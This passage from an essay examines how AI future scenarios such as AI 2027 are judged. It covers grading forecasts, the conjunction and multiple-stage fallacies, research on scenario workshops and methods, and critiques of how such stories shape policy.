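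The earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*, has received a much looser assessment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after Kokotajlo wrote it. That post launched *AI 2027*, which the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote with Kokotajlo, so the praise comes from a colleague. It also judges the story as a whole instead of scoring each claim, and people who know what happened tend to notice the passages that fit and read vague ones generously.

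Another problem is that the claims that matter most to a reader are usually the last ones anyone can grade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post, grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about the coming of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind and American companies to keep a lasting advantage through secret algorithms. The scorecard marks this wrong because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. It leaves AGI by 2027 and a formal American government project open, and marks the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending. Getting the early claims right is only modest evidence for the later ones. A writer can predict revenue accurately by extending a curve and still be wrong about whether machines will take over research.

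### Grading a story that isn't a forecast

*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, so it is fair to score its accuracy. Most scenario sets are not meant to predict, and their writers think that scoring them misses the point. For example, at most one of the British government's five scenarios for 2030 can come close to what happens, but that does not make the other four mistakes.

Success is just as hard to interpret. The five scenarios are so spread out on the office's capability scale that at least one will be within a point of whatever happens by 2030. Shell's reputation is weak evidence for a similar reason, since its first set contained six scenarios and people remember the one that included a disruption of oil supplies.

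A warning can also prevent what it describes. Suppose a scenario shows a blackout in 2030 after laboratories stop checking their models, and a minister who reads it makes those checks compulsory. If there is no blackout, a grader would mark the scenario wrong, though it may have done more good than an accurate forecast would have.

Readers don't always notice that scenarios are exempt from grading. Future Fabulators' *scenario methods*, a collection of techniques for workshop leaders, quotes the futurist Joseph Coates, who found it "difficult to tell them apart" when scenarios had no label saying whether they were forecasts. Scenario writers also can't learn from their mistakes if nobody can mark their scenarios wrong.

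One solution is to test the links between events, such as the British office's link from capability to adoption. In 2030 a researcher could check whether the countries and industries with access to the best systems adopted them faster, whichever of the five scenarios came closest to what happened. Scenarios written from a factor map suit this test because the links are already listed, although a correct link can be hard to detect when other factors push the opposite way.

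### Why detail persuades

A ten-step storyline has an even chance of happening in full only if each step is 93 percent likely given the ones before. If each step is 80 percent likely, as in the first section's example, the chance is only 11 percent. Most readers don't do this calculation. They tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together, which extra detail often improves.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). It is the mistake of judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice. About 85 percent of the students they asked thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she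 was a bank teller. The first claim cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In another experiment, at a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year. The analysts typically answered 0.14 percent. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations, and typically answered 0.47 percent. The second scenario is a special case of the first, yet the analysts rated it more than three times as likely, because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

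Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios appeal to people partly because added detail makes a story easier to believe. If a writer starts with "governments sign a binding agreement on AI" and adds a blackout, leaked emails and an election, the agreement becomes easier to believe in, though the longer story is less likely than the agreement alone.

Critics have objected that ordinary speakers use "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "supported by the description", so people who choose the feminist bank teller may be answering a different question. The objection has some merit, and fewer people make the mistake when asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description. It is weaker against the Poland experiment, where professionals gave percentages and each group saw only one version.

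A scenario's ending is more likely than its exact storyline, because other histories can lead to the same ending. Suppose the storyline has an 11 percent chance and five other routes have a 5 percent chance each. If no two of these six routes can both happen, the ending has a 36 percent chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* therefore shows that the story is unlikely to happen exactly as written, which *AI 2027* never claimed it would, but gives little evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

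Splitting a story into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People often estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A reader who gives each of ten steps an 80 percent chance will conclude that the whole story has about an 11 percent chance, but its chance is about 60 percent if the real figure for each step, given the earlier ones, is 95 percent.

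### Preparing readers instead of convincing them

Defenders of scenarios reply that persuasion is partly the purpose, because managers and ministers usually believe too firmly in one future and a vivid story about another can make them less certain. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias, the pull of a coherent story, to correct another, overconfidence. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Since people's ranges are normally much too narrow, this was probably an improvement.

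Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for long studies of expert forecasts, found that working through scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had specialists work through branching scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they went into more detail, their probabilities for the different branches rose until they added up to more than 100 percent. Someone who gave each of five scenarios a 30 percent chance, for example, would reach a total of 150 percent. The specialists who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were normally the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates the most.

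These findings are largely consistent. Scenarios make people take more futures seriously, which helps those who have considered too few but harms those who then have to assign each future a probability. The findings suggest using a set of scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan and estimating probabilities some other way.

Tversky and Kahneman used single sentences, Schoemaker's participants were students, and Tetlock's scenarios were about national politics. None of them tested how a story as long as *AI 2027* affects a reader who knows little about the subject. A researcher could test this by asking people for their estimates, giving some the long story, others a set of short scenarios and others a plain list of claims, then asking again a few months later.

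People who run scenario workshops often judge success differently. For Future Fabulators, the most rewarding moment comes when participants recognise the scenarios as exaggerated versions of their own present. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, likewise write that looking ahead can mean being prepared rather than predicting. Their article grew out of two workshops at the University of Southampton, which drew on disciplines from engineering to history. They also think a good narrative doesn't guarantee that planning will succeed. But being prepared is harder to measure than being right, and Future Fabulators describes how to usefully evaluate the methods as a big, unresolved problem.

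### Four methods on the same material

Scenarios seem to depend on more than the facts behind them. In *Roads Less Travelled* (2009), which Future Fabulators quotes at length, Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz used four methods on the same material and got different stories, different insights and, in their words, "qualitatively different participant experiences".

The last column of the table gives an invented example of each method, used to forecast whether governments will agree on binding limits to automated AI research.

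| Method | How it works | Strength, according to Curry and Schultz | What it might produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis matrix | Crosses two uncertainties | Alternative outcomes for one issue at one scale | Four answers, depending on rivalry and the speed of research |
| Causal layered analysis | Digs from headlines through social causes and world views to underlying myths, then builds up again from a different myth | Conversations about the beliefs behind the issue | A future where governments stop thinking of AI as a race |
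| Manoa approach | Takes at least three emerging changes, follows their knock-on effects and lets them collide | Many details at every level of a possible future | A strange world decades from now in which the agreement is a side issue |
| Scenario archetypes | Fits the issue to a fixed set of story types | Certain coverage of a chosen set of world views | One story each of continuity, collapse, discipline and transformation |

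The four story types in the last row come from the futurist James Dator. A team that uses them will write about a collapse whether or not its evidence points to one, while a team that uses two axes will do so only if an axis leads there. Neither team is wrong, but whether a minister reads about a collapse depends partly on which method the consultants prefer.

Curry and Schultz call their comparison exploratory, and they took part in it as practitioners. Two groups using the same method might also write different stories, so the size of the differences between methods means little until someone measures how much stories vary within one method. Curry and Schultz recommend combining methods, which enriches the stories but makes it even harder to tell where a given feature came from. Factor maps have a similar problem within a single method, since changing one or two scores can reverse the outcome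 for the treaty.

### What researchers check

Barnett and colleagues give a good picture of what counts as evaluation in computing research. For each of the 59 papers in their review, they recorded who wrote the scenarios, who evaluated them and how much say the participants had. They did not record whether anything in the scenarios later happened, and given what the papers were for, this is understandable:

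| Main purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what stakeholders need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technology futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats | 10 |
| Explore reactions to new technologies | 5 |

In most of these studies, researchers evaluate a scenario by asking people to react to the technology in it. For example, older people might read a story about a voice assistant that gives health advice and say how they would want it to behave. Their answers are useful to a designer but don't show whether the scenario is accurate. Accuracy matters more for the ten papers that anticipate threats, because a team that prepares for the wrong attacks wastes its effort. Four of the ten were about AI and appeared in 2024, so somebody could soon check whether the harms they describe have occurred.

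The evaluators were often not independent of the writers. In 12 of the 17 papers where participants helped create the scenarios without having equal authority, the people who wrote the scenarios also evaluated them. However, non-experts had an important role in writing or judging the scenarios in 64 percent of all the papers, so the field does not rely only on its own members. The review covers one publisher's library and excludes futures studies journals, where tests of the methods are more likely to appear.

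When researchers judge scenarios, they may reward features that mislead readers. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time, and analysed 119 responses. They told participants that a scenario should be creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid the best tenth a bonus of two pounds. These criteria suited the study's aim of collecting a wide range of worries. But being specific and believable is also what made the analysts of 1982 overrate an invasion of Poland, so a high mark is not evidence that a story is likely.

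None of these studies compares scenarios written from a factor map with scenarios written freely. Curry and Schultz's four methods all give writers a structure, while Kieslich and colleagues' participants wrote without a map and had no comparison group that used one. The available grades don't settle the question either. *AI 2027*, written forwards one period at a time, has been graded because it made dated predictions. The map-based sets mostly describe a situation in 2030 or later and give no probability for it, so they haven't been shown to be right or wrong.

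A fair comparison would give several teams the same question and reading, and randomly assign half of them to draw a map first. Judges who don't know which teams drew maps would then look for contradictions, missing actors, and surprising but defensible events in the scenarios. They could do that within a month. Checking the predictions would take years and require many teams, because with only a few, one lucky guess about an election could decide the result.

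### Stories that steer policy

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that a scenario can do harm even if its readers never mistake it for a forecast, by making some policies seem natural and others unthinkable. The paper uses Sheila Jasanoff's concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future achieved with the help of technology, which institutions adopt and act on.

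Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence is likely to wipe out humanity unless governments can halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen presents technology and free markets as the way to solve every material problem in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) says in its research philosophy that affected communities should decide what gets built and be able to refuse harmful systems.

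They find that all three make the same kind of argument despite their opposite aims. Each describes a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or a transfer of power to communities. Readers who accept this framing then choose between extremes and stop discussing less dramatic options, such as trying a rule on a small scale and revising it.

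The argument is weakest where it links these texts to policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in laws and strategies from the European Union to China. For instance, they criticise the American executive order of 2023 for treating the amount of computing power used in training as a measure of danger. But they say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. A simpler explanation for the computing threshold is that officials can measure computing power. Manifestos also differ from scenario sets, which are meant to keep several futures open.

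A single storyline is more exposed to the criticism that scenarios narrow readers' thinking. *AI 2027* answers that a concrete story is easier to attack than an abstract one. The team behind it offered prizes for the best rival scenarios, wrote a second ending, and graded its own claims, some of which had failed. This is a better defence than most manifestos could offer, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because superintelligence arrives within a few years in both endings. Readers who doubt that premise can't express their doubt by choosing between the endings, and the many people who reply to a famous story may still argue on its terms.

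Townend and colleagues argue that no single person or group controls a public narrative, which can shift its focus or become "hijacked" as others take it up. For example, if a scenario warns of a dangerous race between two countries, a company that wants fewer rules could quote only the chapter in which the rival is catching up. A scenario's sponsor can also shape it from the start, as critics say of Shell's scenarios. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar's view that scenarios are "always selective and political".

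Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather base policy on the observed effects of AI systems, with trials, incident records and compensation for people who are harmed. They want policymakers to treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. They raise the objection that nobody can observe some catastrophes until it is too late to respond, but reply that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island and that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. They leave open whether the comparison holds for systems that could escape human control. If it doesn't, policymakers will have to rely on scenarios for the risks where they have the fewest observations to check them against.
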